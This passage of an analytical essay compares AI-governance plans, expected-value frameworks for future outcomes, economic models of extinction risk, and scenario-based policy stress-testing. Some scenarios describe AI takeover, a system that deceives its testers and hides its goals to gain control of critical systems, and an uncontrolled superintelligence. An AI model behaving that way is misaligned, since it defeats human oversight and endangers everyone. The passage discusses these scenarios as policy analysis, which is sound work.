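In favor of Plan A, AI 2040 argues that even a well-run halt under Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Plan A would have to survive for about as long, but its members would get richer every year they stayed in. If it failed, it would also leave behind more safety research than a failed halt, because researchers would have had stronger systems to study.

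Lifland gave no estimates for Plan S, but a rough calculation can compare it with Plan A. Suppose a halt that lasts until researchers know how to build safe AI avoids takeover 95 percent of the time, and a halt that collapses avoids it 25 percent of the time, the same as Plan D. If the halt has probability p of lasting, Plan S's chance of avoiding takeover is 0.95p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.70p. This equals Plan A's 72 percent when p is about 0.67, so under these assumptions Plan S is more likely than Plan A to avoid takeover only if the halt has more than about a two-in-three chance of lasting long enough.

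Someone who expects alignment to be harder might put Plan A's chance of avoiding takeover at 50 percent instead of 72. The halt would then need only a 36 percent chance of lasting to do as well. AI 2040 similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that the choice between the two plans depends on how durable a US-China deal would be and how hard alignment is.

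## How is the worth of a good future weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

If we compare Plan S with Plan A only by their chances of avoiding takeover, we treat every future without a takeover as equally good, whether people cure most diseases or life stays much as it is now for centuries. This doesn't affect the choice when one plan is better on every measure, as Plan A is against Plans B to D in Lifland's estimates. But a safer plan can also make a great future less likely, and then someone who considers only the risk of catastrophe may choose the worse plan.

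### Two plans and a middling future

Expected value is the average worth of a plan's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, a great future 1 and a middling future some number m in between. Two invented plans could then look like this:

| | Catastrophe (0) | Middling (m) | Great (1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 + 0.6m |
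| Plan Y | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.4 + 0.2m |

The chance of survival is 80 percent under Plan X and 60 percent under Plan Y. Plan X is worth 0.2 + 0.6m and Plan Y is worth 0.4 + 0.2m, so they are worth the same when m is 0.5. If m is 0.8, X is worth more, 0.68 against 0.56. If m is 0.1, Y is worth more, 0.42 against 0.26, even though its risk of catastrophe is twice as high.

Switching from X to Y moves 40 percentage points of probability out of the middling future, half to the great future and half to catastrophe. Each point moved to the great future adds 1 − m in worth, and each point moved to catastrophe subtracts m. So the choice depends on whether a middling future is closer in worth to a great one or to a catastrophe.

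People can find their own m by imagining a gamble between a great future and extinction. Someone might give up a guaranteed middling future for this gamble only if the chance of a great future were at least 90 percent. Their m is then 0.9, and they should choose X.

### Survival times flourishing

In the "Better Futures" essays, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that most futures people would call good are worth only a small fraction of the best ones. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement from their research group, Forethought, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing this century destroys almost all of the future's value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if nothing does, as a share of the best feasible future, which is defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things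 could go. With m at 0.1, Plan X has an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.325, for an expected value of 0.26, while Plan Y has an S of 0.6 and an F of 0.7, for an expected value of 0.42.

MacAskill thinks that S, the chance of survival, is above 80 percent and that F, the value of the future if we survive, is below 10 percent of the best future's value. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 percent of the best future's value (0.2 × 10). Raising F to its maximum would add 72 percent (0.8 × 90). Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would add 2 percent, as much as removing all the risk.

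| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

S is higher than F in every row, but someone who expects AI to go badly could put S at 25 percent and F at 40 percent. Perfect survival would then add 30 percentage points and perfect flourishing only 15, so survival would be the bigger problem. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who are fairly hopeful about survival than for those who expect a takeover.

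A further argument is that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it seems if badly run worlds are more likely to need saving. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. F is then 10 percent on average. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 38 / (38 + 2), or 95 percent, and the expected F falls to 1.9 percent. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what the 10 percent average suggests.

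### Why F might be so low

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on an Earth that is once again a natural paradise. Most people would consider this close to perfect, but the essays give several ways it could still miss out on most of the achievable value.

The future might be too small. If extra happy lives make the world better, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a single solar system full of them. People could also treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and lose whatever is distinctive about human values. They could also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. A future full of machines in constant bliss would be close to ideal if only pleasant experience matters, but close to worthless if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and achievement.

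If a future's value is the product of such features instead of their sum, the future can do well on each of them and still be poor overall. Ten features that each reach 80 percent of their best give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent of the best possible value.

The authors admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They define value through gambles, so if common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, a 60 percent chance of a near-best future with a 40 percent chance of extinction would be better than having that utopia for certain. Many readers will reject this gamble and conclude that the utopia must be worth more. (MacAskill and Moorhouse add that hoping for the gamble to happen doesn't make it right to impose it on other people.)

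Moorhouse also warns, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that a low percentage can make a future sound barren when it would be wonderful to live in. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes two criticisms of the multiplication. The first is that the factors range from zero to one, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The second is that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10⁻²⁰ of the best. The response takes this to mean that work on flourishing could be astronomically more important than work on survival, but the same result could equally be a reason to distrust the model.

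MacAskill sees tractability, or how much difference people can make, as the weakest point in the case for working on flourishing. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for digital minds or for dividing up space need wide agreement. People also already want to survive. The US government values a life at about $10 million, so cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American by 0.1 percentage points would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Nobody has a comparable wish to see distant galaxies used well, so the subject is neglected, but support is also hard to find. The work may also take years to produce results, and superintelligence could already exist by then. MacAskill therefore claims only that flourishing deserves a priority similar to survival.

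### Bostrom's rule of acceptable outcomes

Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" is an older and simpler rule that leaves out F. Under maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule with an example about bioterrorism. In the example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. The future is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without this government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it, yet someone who follows maxipok would still choose the government.

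Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. A civilisation that starts out good enough might improve until it is close to the best possible. In the example with Plans X and Y, m would then be near 1, and X would be the right choice.

Forethought doubts that most futures would converge like this. An immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. Wealth might help, because people who have all they want for themselves could spend the rest on doing good. But they could also spend it on building ever more temples to their god.

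In response to *Against Maxipok*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so a counterexample doesn't refute it. Another reply was that most ways of permanently locking in a bad arrangement might leave the future with less than 10 percent of its potential value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes.

This last reply partly succeeds in defending Maxipok. If anything permanently below 0.1 counts as a catastrophe and m is 0.05, the middling future isn't acceptable, so X has only a 20 percent chance of an acceptable outcome and Y has a 40 percent chance. Maxipok then favours Y, which also has the higher expected value. It also correctly favours X when m is above 0.5. But when m is between 0.1 and 0.5, Maxipok wrongly favours X, because the middling future counts as acceptable even though Y still has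 the higher expected value.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have asked the narrower question of how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) starts with a model in which AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones chose the first figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt and calls the second "completely made up".

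The worth of a year of life depends on consumption c, with today's American average set to 1:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Death is worth 0, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The parameter γ controls how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. At γ = 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, based on estimates of about $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for the consumption.

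With γ = 2, this gives u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life today is worth 6, doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. With γ = 1, the value of life has no upper limit. It reaches 8.3 at ten times today's consumption and 10 at 55 times.

It makes sense to keep using the AI as long as the yearly risk of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a year of life in years of consumption, is smaller than yearly growth. Today a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1 percent risk counts as a 6 percent loss, which is less than the 10 percent growth. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further growth, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

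| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever their γ, because 2 percent × 6 is 12 percent, which is already more than 10 percent. For γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none.

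Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI arrives, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. AI might raise growth to 10 percent or immediately make consumption infinite, and it might also raise life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
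|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, which alone would justify a risk of 1 in 7, or 14.3 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people half of this gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk is half as large, which gives the 7.1 percent figure.

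Longer lives matter much more than greater wealth because each extra year of life is worth as much as any other at the same level of consumption, while extra wealth has diminishing returns. At γ = 2, doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The result therefore depends more on whether AI would extend lives than on whether it would bring 10 percent growth or unlimited wealth.

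The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. He leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the model to include pauses, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

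### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines the delay of superintelligence from a "person-affecting" view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough.

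His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

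The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs the lives of about 2.5 percent of the people now alive. For research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
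| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under the assumptions in the first row, Bostrom's formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, whatever the starting risk. Below that level, another year of research would save fewer people now alive than would die during that year.

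An early launch is best when research reduces the risk either very quickly or very slowly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 90 percent of it each year, the best wait is 1.7 years. If research removes only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can study the system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also has its main pause at that stage, but Scott Alexander's willingness to extend it from 2035 to 2100 would be hard to justify on Bostrom's assumptions. At today's death rate, about four in five people alive in 2035 would die by 2100. The case for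 a long pause would be stronger if the AI available during it greatly reduced deaths.

Giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and many of them would not live to see a safer, later one. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing research into military programmes or building up the potential for sudden, rapid progress, which Davidson worries about in Plan A. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

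### What the critics dispute

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Several critics on LessWrong focus on the person-affecting view. One argues that this view largely decides the answer in advance, because if only people now alive count and only AI can save them from death, humanity should obviously gamble. The critic adds that existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis of their interests should include that concern.

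In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complicated ethics. He also argues that governments act more like people who want to benefit their current citizens than like people who care equally about everyone who might ever live. This seems right about most budgets, but a government that spends little on future generations can still be horrified by the prospect of there being none.

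Other critics object that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom agrees that this would favour a later launch, but notes that progress in that field has been slow.

The 97 percent figure also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Few people would accept this, which suggests that they care about more than average life expectancy. Diminishing returns to longer life make the trade look worse, and Bostrom includes them in his later models.

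### One choice under different values

A hypothetical choice shows how much the ranking depends on ethics. People can launch superintelligence now with a 25 percent risk of extinction, or in ten years with an 8 percent risk. With Bostrom's life expectancies, launching now gives people alive today an average of 0.75 × 1,400 = 1,050 years. If they wait, they get an average of about 9 years during the delay, and 78 percent of them live to see the launch, which they then have a 92 percent chance of surviving. That adds 0.78 × 0.92 × 1,400 years, for an average of about 1,012.

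| What counts | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | **1,050** | 1,012 |
| The same, discounted by 3% a year | 24.4 | **25.0** |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after the launch | **48.8** | 42.3 |
| The whole future, as a share of its value if all goes well | 0.75 | **0.92** |

(Only the figures within a row are comparable. Bold marks the better choice.)

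In the second row, discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but barely reduces the loss from an early death. In the third row, impatience is also a reason against waiting, since people want the better life to start soon.

The last row includes everyone who might ever live. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worth waiting even to reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point. This is why Bostrom's earlier work, which did count future people, put reducing existential risk first. But a pandemic or nuclear war could end humanity during the wait, which limits how long it is worth waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, published by Binder in 2021, concludes that people should launch once the yearly percentage gain in the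 chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1 percent, they would stop waiting when another year of research raised the chance of success by less than 0.1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a reasonable gamble even then. He also warns that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

Concern for the future doesn't always make people more cautious, though. When Jones greatly reduces the discount rate in his model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves life expectancy unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI doubles it. Birth rates stay the same in the model, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives great weight to the extra people. Someone who cares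 about future people but sees no benefit in creating more of them would reject this result.

All of these calculations treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. Critics of Bostrom's paper point out that a small group with obedient AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Such an outcome has negative value, and there may be no limit to how bad it could get. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness, but still thinks improving good futures is generally a higher priority, partly because he expects terrible ones to be rarer. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* similarly doubts that many future lives would be worse than death if people could end them, but makes an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat.

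Even a small chance of such an outcome can reverse the result in the last row of the table. Suppose that enforcing the ten-year wait requires a world authority, and that this authority has a 2 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth −10. Waiting is then worth 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which is less than the 0.75 for launching now. But if launching now carries the same 2 percent chance, because whoever controls the first superintelligence might become a tyrant, its value falls to 0.73 − 0.20 = 0.53, and waiting is better again.

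## Which policy should be chosen when nobody knows which scenario will come?

Governments have to decide whether to act on the risk from AI before anyone knows how large it is. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. If we knew that launching superintelligence carried a 25 percent risk of extinction now and an 8 percent risk in ten years, anyone could calculate which date suited their own values.

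A government that doesn't know which scenario will come can look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably in many scenarios, though it may be best in none. There are several methods for finding one, and they don't always lead to the same policy.

### Running a policy through every scenario

Stress-testing means running a policy through each scenario, recording where it fails and adapting it. *The Futures Toolkit*, a guide from the Government Office for Science, describes a workshop of about two hours for up to 16 people. Each group takes one scenario, treats it as real, and spends an hour deciding whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The groups then put their verdicts in a table. Policies that work in every scenario can go ahead, and those that work in none need revising. The team can modify the rest or keep them as contingency plans.

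The one strict rule in the worksheet for organisers, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), is that groups must not change a scenario to make a policy work better. Doing so is tempting for people who have spent a year on the policy. Guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) similarly warns of confirmation bias.

As an invented example, suppose companies must pass safety tests to get a licence to release a frontier AI model in Britain. This policy would fare very differently in the five UK scenarios.

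| Scenario | What happens | Verdict | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Licensing works, but other measures already contain most harms | Hardly needed | Keep the paperwork light |
| Open Frontier | Criminals download open-weight models that nobody submitted for testing | Fails | Add defences against misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards, so one test serves several countries | Robust | None |
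| Transformation Economy | American companies dominate, and Britain can't afford to turn them away | Modify | License jointly with allies |
| Take-Off | An American partnership uses the leading system for months before its release, and the system deceives its testers | Fails | Cover training and internal use, by treaty |

The Government Office for Science advises teams to look for changes that recur across scenarios, and to separate what they can do now from what requires influencing others. Working with other governments, for example, would help in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and Britain could start before knowing which was coming.

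The official verdicts are slightly confusing because the toolkit uses "redundant" where its accompanying blank form, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses "will not work". The licence is redundant in Slow Burn and doesn't work in Take-Off. Recording these results separately is useful because an unneeded licence creates some extra paperwork, while one that fails could leave the country unprotected.

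Officials can also test a policy against shocks. In one of the office's examples, the expectation is that AI systems will have to pass agreed safety checks, but it turns out that nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. That would undermine the licence in all five scenarios.

Testing a policy can only reveal failures in the scenarios that the team includes. The UK health department tested its strategies only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, all of which have strong AI. A strategy could pass all three tests and still fail in Slow Burn, for example if hospitals trained fewer radiologists because they expected AI to replace them, and the AI never became good enough.

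### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a similar exercise. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. They had combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five scenarios that the hosts chose for 2030:

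- In AI Stall, AI is barely more capable than today's but much more widely used.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from matching them at everything.
- In Hypercompetition, rival companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- In Hyperpower, a single company or state controls the only one.
- In Rogue ASI, nobody controls it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

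The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of such systems in that time would make it irresponsible to have no plan. The hosts had favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, which made this finding likely, but the argument doesn't depend on how many of the scenarios contain superintelligence.

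Some results of the discussions were less predictable. The group that studied AI Stall concluded that adoption alone would transform national security. Participants who imagined a superintelligence under Chinese control found no benefits in it, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Those who imagined one under American control, which Canadians might expect to be safer, named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too wide. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence.

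Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into two lists. "No regrets" policies, such as protection for whistleblowers and better detection of new viruses, would probably help in most or all scenarios. "Necessary bets" address the dangers of one scenario. For Rogue ASI, these include the ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

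Some "no regrets" policies could still do harm, including the first on the list, wide adoption of reliable AI tools. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, the leading system appears reliable because it hides its goals, and it gains control over critical systems through hurried adoption. Canada's government seems to have embraced adoption more readily than the warnings. According to Policy Forum Politique (2026), a series of expert views on national security, the government's June 2026 AI strategy emphasizes the economic benefits but does not address security and military considerations.

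### Three rules and three winners

When one policy is excellent in most scenarios and disastrous in another, stress-testing doesn't settle what to do, so a government needs a decision rule. Suppose it scores the results of three policies from 0 to 10. One is conditional regulation, which here means rules that stay fairly loose until AI systems show dangerous abilities. All the numbers are invented.

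| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Conditional regulation | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Halt | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If slow progress has a probability of 0.6, continued progress 0.3 and take-off 0.1, the expected values are:

- Light regulation: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1
- Conditional regulation: 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.3
- Halt: 5

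Light regulation wins, but a more cautious government might instead choose the policy with the best worst case. The lowest scores are 0 for light regulation, 4 for conditional regulation and 5 for the halt, so that government would choose the halt.

A third rule uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for that scenario. The best scores in the three scenarios are 10, 7 and 5. A policy's regret in each scenario is the best score minus its own.

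| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional regulation | 2 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Halt | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Conditional regulation has the smallest maximum regret. Three reasonable people could therefore agree on every score and each choose a different policy.

### What each rule assumes

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, but rough ones may be enough. Light regulation scores 2 points more than conditional regulation in slow progress and 4 points less in take-off, so it has the higher expected value whenever slow progress is more than twice as likely as take-off. Ministers who disagree about the exact odds may still agree on whether slow progress is that much more likely. The halt scores higher than conditional regulation only in take-off, and only by 1 point, so it has the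 higher expected value only if the probability of take-off is more than two-thirds.

Expected value also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Someone who thinks a take-off under light regulation would mean extinction might score it −20 instead of 0. The expected value of light regulation then falls from 8.1 to 6.1, and conditional regulation becomes the best choice, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

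The best-worst-case rule ignores probability. It would choose the halt even if take-off had a one-in-a-million chance, and even if the halt scored only 4.1 in every scenario. This much caution makes sense against an opponent who looks for the weakest point, as criminals and hostile states do, but no such opponent sets the pace of technical progress. The rule also assumes that the table contains the true worst case. If some countries secretly broke the halt and its score in take-off fell to 3, conditional regulation would have the best worst case.

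Minimising the largest regret needs no probabilities either, but the choice depends on which policies are under discussion. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of emergency defences that scores 10 in take-off and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 10, so the government rejects it. But the best score in take-off is now 10, so the largest regret of conditional regulation rises to 6, while that of the halt stays at 5. The government would then switch from conditional regulation to a halt because of a policy it has rejected. One could defend the switch by saying that the proposal showed how much better a take-off might go, but a lobbyist could also propose a policy just to cause such a switch.

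Conditional regulation comes second under the other two rules, so it is a reasonable compromise for a cabinet that can't agree on a rule.

### Robust decision making

Real futures vary in far more ways than three columns can show. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then researchers at RAND, developed a method called robust decision making that uses a computer to test policies in thousands of futures:

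1. Analysts list the uncertain factors, the policies and the measures of success, and build a model that connects them.
2. The computer runs each policy through thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. An algorithm searches the runs in which a policy failed for conditions that they share.
4. The analysts revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that conditional regulation fails in 1,800 of 10,000 simulated futures. The algorithm finds 2,000 futures in which AI capability doubles in less than four months and the regulator takes more than six months to act. The policy fails in 1,500 of these, which is 83 percent of all its failures. The analysts could therefore add emergency powers that let the regulator act within weeks, then check whether the new version fails in other futures.

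In any set of scenarios, the share that ends badly is not a probability, so the policy doesn't have an 18 percent chance of failing. Decision-makers use probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be for them to prefer another policy. An example is the rule that light regulation is the better choice if slow progress is more than twice as likely as take-off.

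Planners have used the method for water supply, where hydrologists know fairly well how rain fills a reservoir. For AI, the model would have to show how chips, algorithms and automated research turn into new capabilities, how those capabilities lead to benefits, misuse or loss of control, and how quickly governments and rivals respond. Experts disagree about nearly every link. If analysts assume that AI systems which automate research will improve explosively, slow-acting policies will fail in most runs, but in far fewer if they assume that experiments and factories hold progress back. They could run both versions and look for policies that work in both, but they can't simulate a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

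AI governance does not seem to have such a model yet. One proposal is to build an open-source version that think tanks could adapt to test their plans against tens of thousands of futures. These would include sudden political events, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and would differ in whether the island's chip factories survive and what the US has stockpiled. But think tanks using the same model would miss the same things, and AI companies could use it to predict what their critics will do. Many think tanks may also be too busy to use it.

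Researchers have tried simpler ways to handle large numbers of futures, and Corin Katzke reviews several of them for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios. Hua and Belfield tested European competition law against five factors with 486 possible combinations, but to keep the work manageable they considered nearly every factor separately. This misses effects that appear only when factors combine. For example, someone might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive later, but sooner if it turns out to be easy to make safe.

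Kilian and colleagues started with 14 factors, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. They used experts' forecasts to reduce these combinations to four scenarios, so the scenarios are only as predictive as the forecasts. Clarke and colleagues instead mapped how 26 factors influence one another and the risk of existential catastrophe. Their map can represent a policy as a change to one factor, but a mistake in the map could make the result wrong.

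### Katzke's scheme

The review also sets out a way to judge AI strategies. In each scenario, the analyst asks whether a strategy blocks the threat models (ways an existential catastrophe could happen) and whether it advances a theory of victory (a way to avoid one). The threats fall into four groups: deliberate misuse, competition that pushes everyone towards danger, accidents, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

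Katzke lists several difficulties with the threat models. It is unclear which of them are both plausible and existential, since a huge cyberattack might be terrible without threatening humanity's future. But an analyst can't simply leave out smaller disasters, because AI-generated misinformation could weaken a society's response to other threats, and a serious accident could frighten governments into acting in time. Reducing existential risk from AI is also not quite the same as making the future better. A strategy that delayed AI might leave humanity more exposed to a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop, and the scheme doesn't count the welfare of AI systems.

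Theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids several. But researchers have developed fewer of them, and Katzke wants them to be plausible, to guide action and to be sustainable. Sustainability is demanding because yearly risks accumulate. If a strategy holds the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 percent a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the yearly risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed about 10 percent. A strategy that only holds the risk steady could still give people time to find a better one.

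Ideally, a strategy would work in every scenario, but Katzke thinks each strategy is more likely to work in some and fail in others. People then have to judge which group of scenarios is more probable, so they still need forecasts. Scenario planning can show which forecasts matter.

### Resilience or prevention?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take one of the two well-known sides in the argument over which AI policies are robust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and want policy to prioritise resilience and reduce uncertainty. They oppose nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in a few hands) because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

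If an AI model could help terrorists design a virus, nonproliferation would mean that a few trusted companies keep the model locked up. That protection ends if someone steals the model. A resilient society also screens DNA orders, watches for new diseases and can make vaccines quickly. These defences still work after a theft, and they work against viruses designed without AI.

Another advantage of resilience is that governments don't need to predict each danger. On their AI as Normal Technology site, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the psychological harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen. They think nobody can predict AI's social effects in three to five years, even if AI systems don't become more capable.

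The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks this approach fails in the scenario that matters most. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable of things the other side assumes AI can't do. A society can recover from a cyberattack and improve its defenses, but it may not be able to recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

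In July 2025, members of both camps held a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen that soon, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time.

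Both sides consider several policies sensible in any future:

- Researchers should work on alignment, but nobody should rely on it as the only defence.
- AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow the industry and notice if a company is secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly.

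They also think that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Much of the joint list resembles the Canadian "no regrets" list, although different people wrote the two lists for different scenarios. This overlap is a good reason to start with these policies, but it isn't evidence that they would be enough, because people who disagree about the future can most easily agree on measures that would do little harm if they turned out to be wrong. Nothing on the joint list would stop a company from openly racing towards superintelligence, and the two sides still disagree about whether other controls could contain strong AGI if alignment failed.

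### Policies that can't wait

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to carry out both "no regrets" policies and "necessary bets" as soon as possible, because progress could be sudden and a policy nobody has started may not be available in time. For AI, they reject what they call the conventional approach of adopting the cheap policies now and keeping the expensive ones ready.

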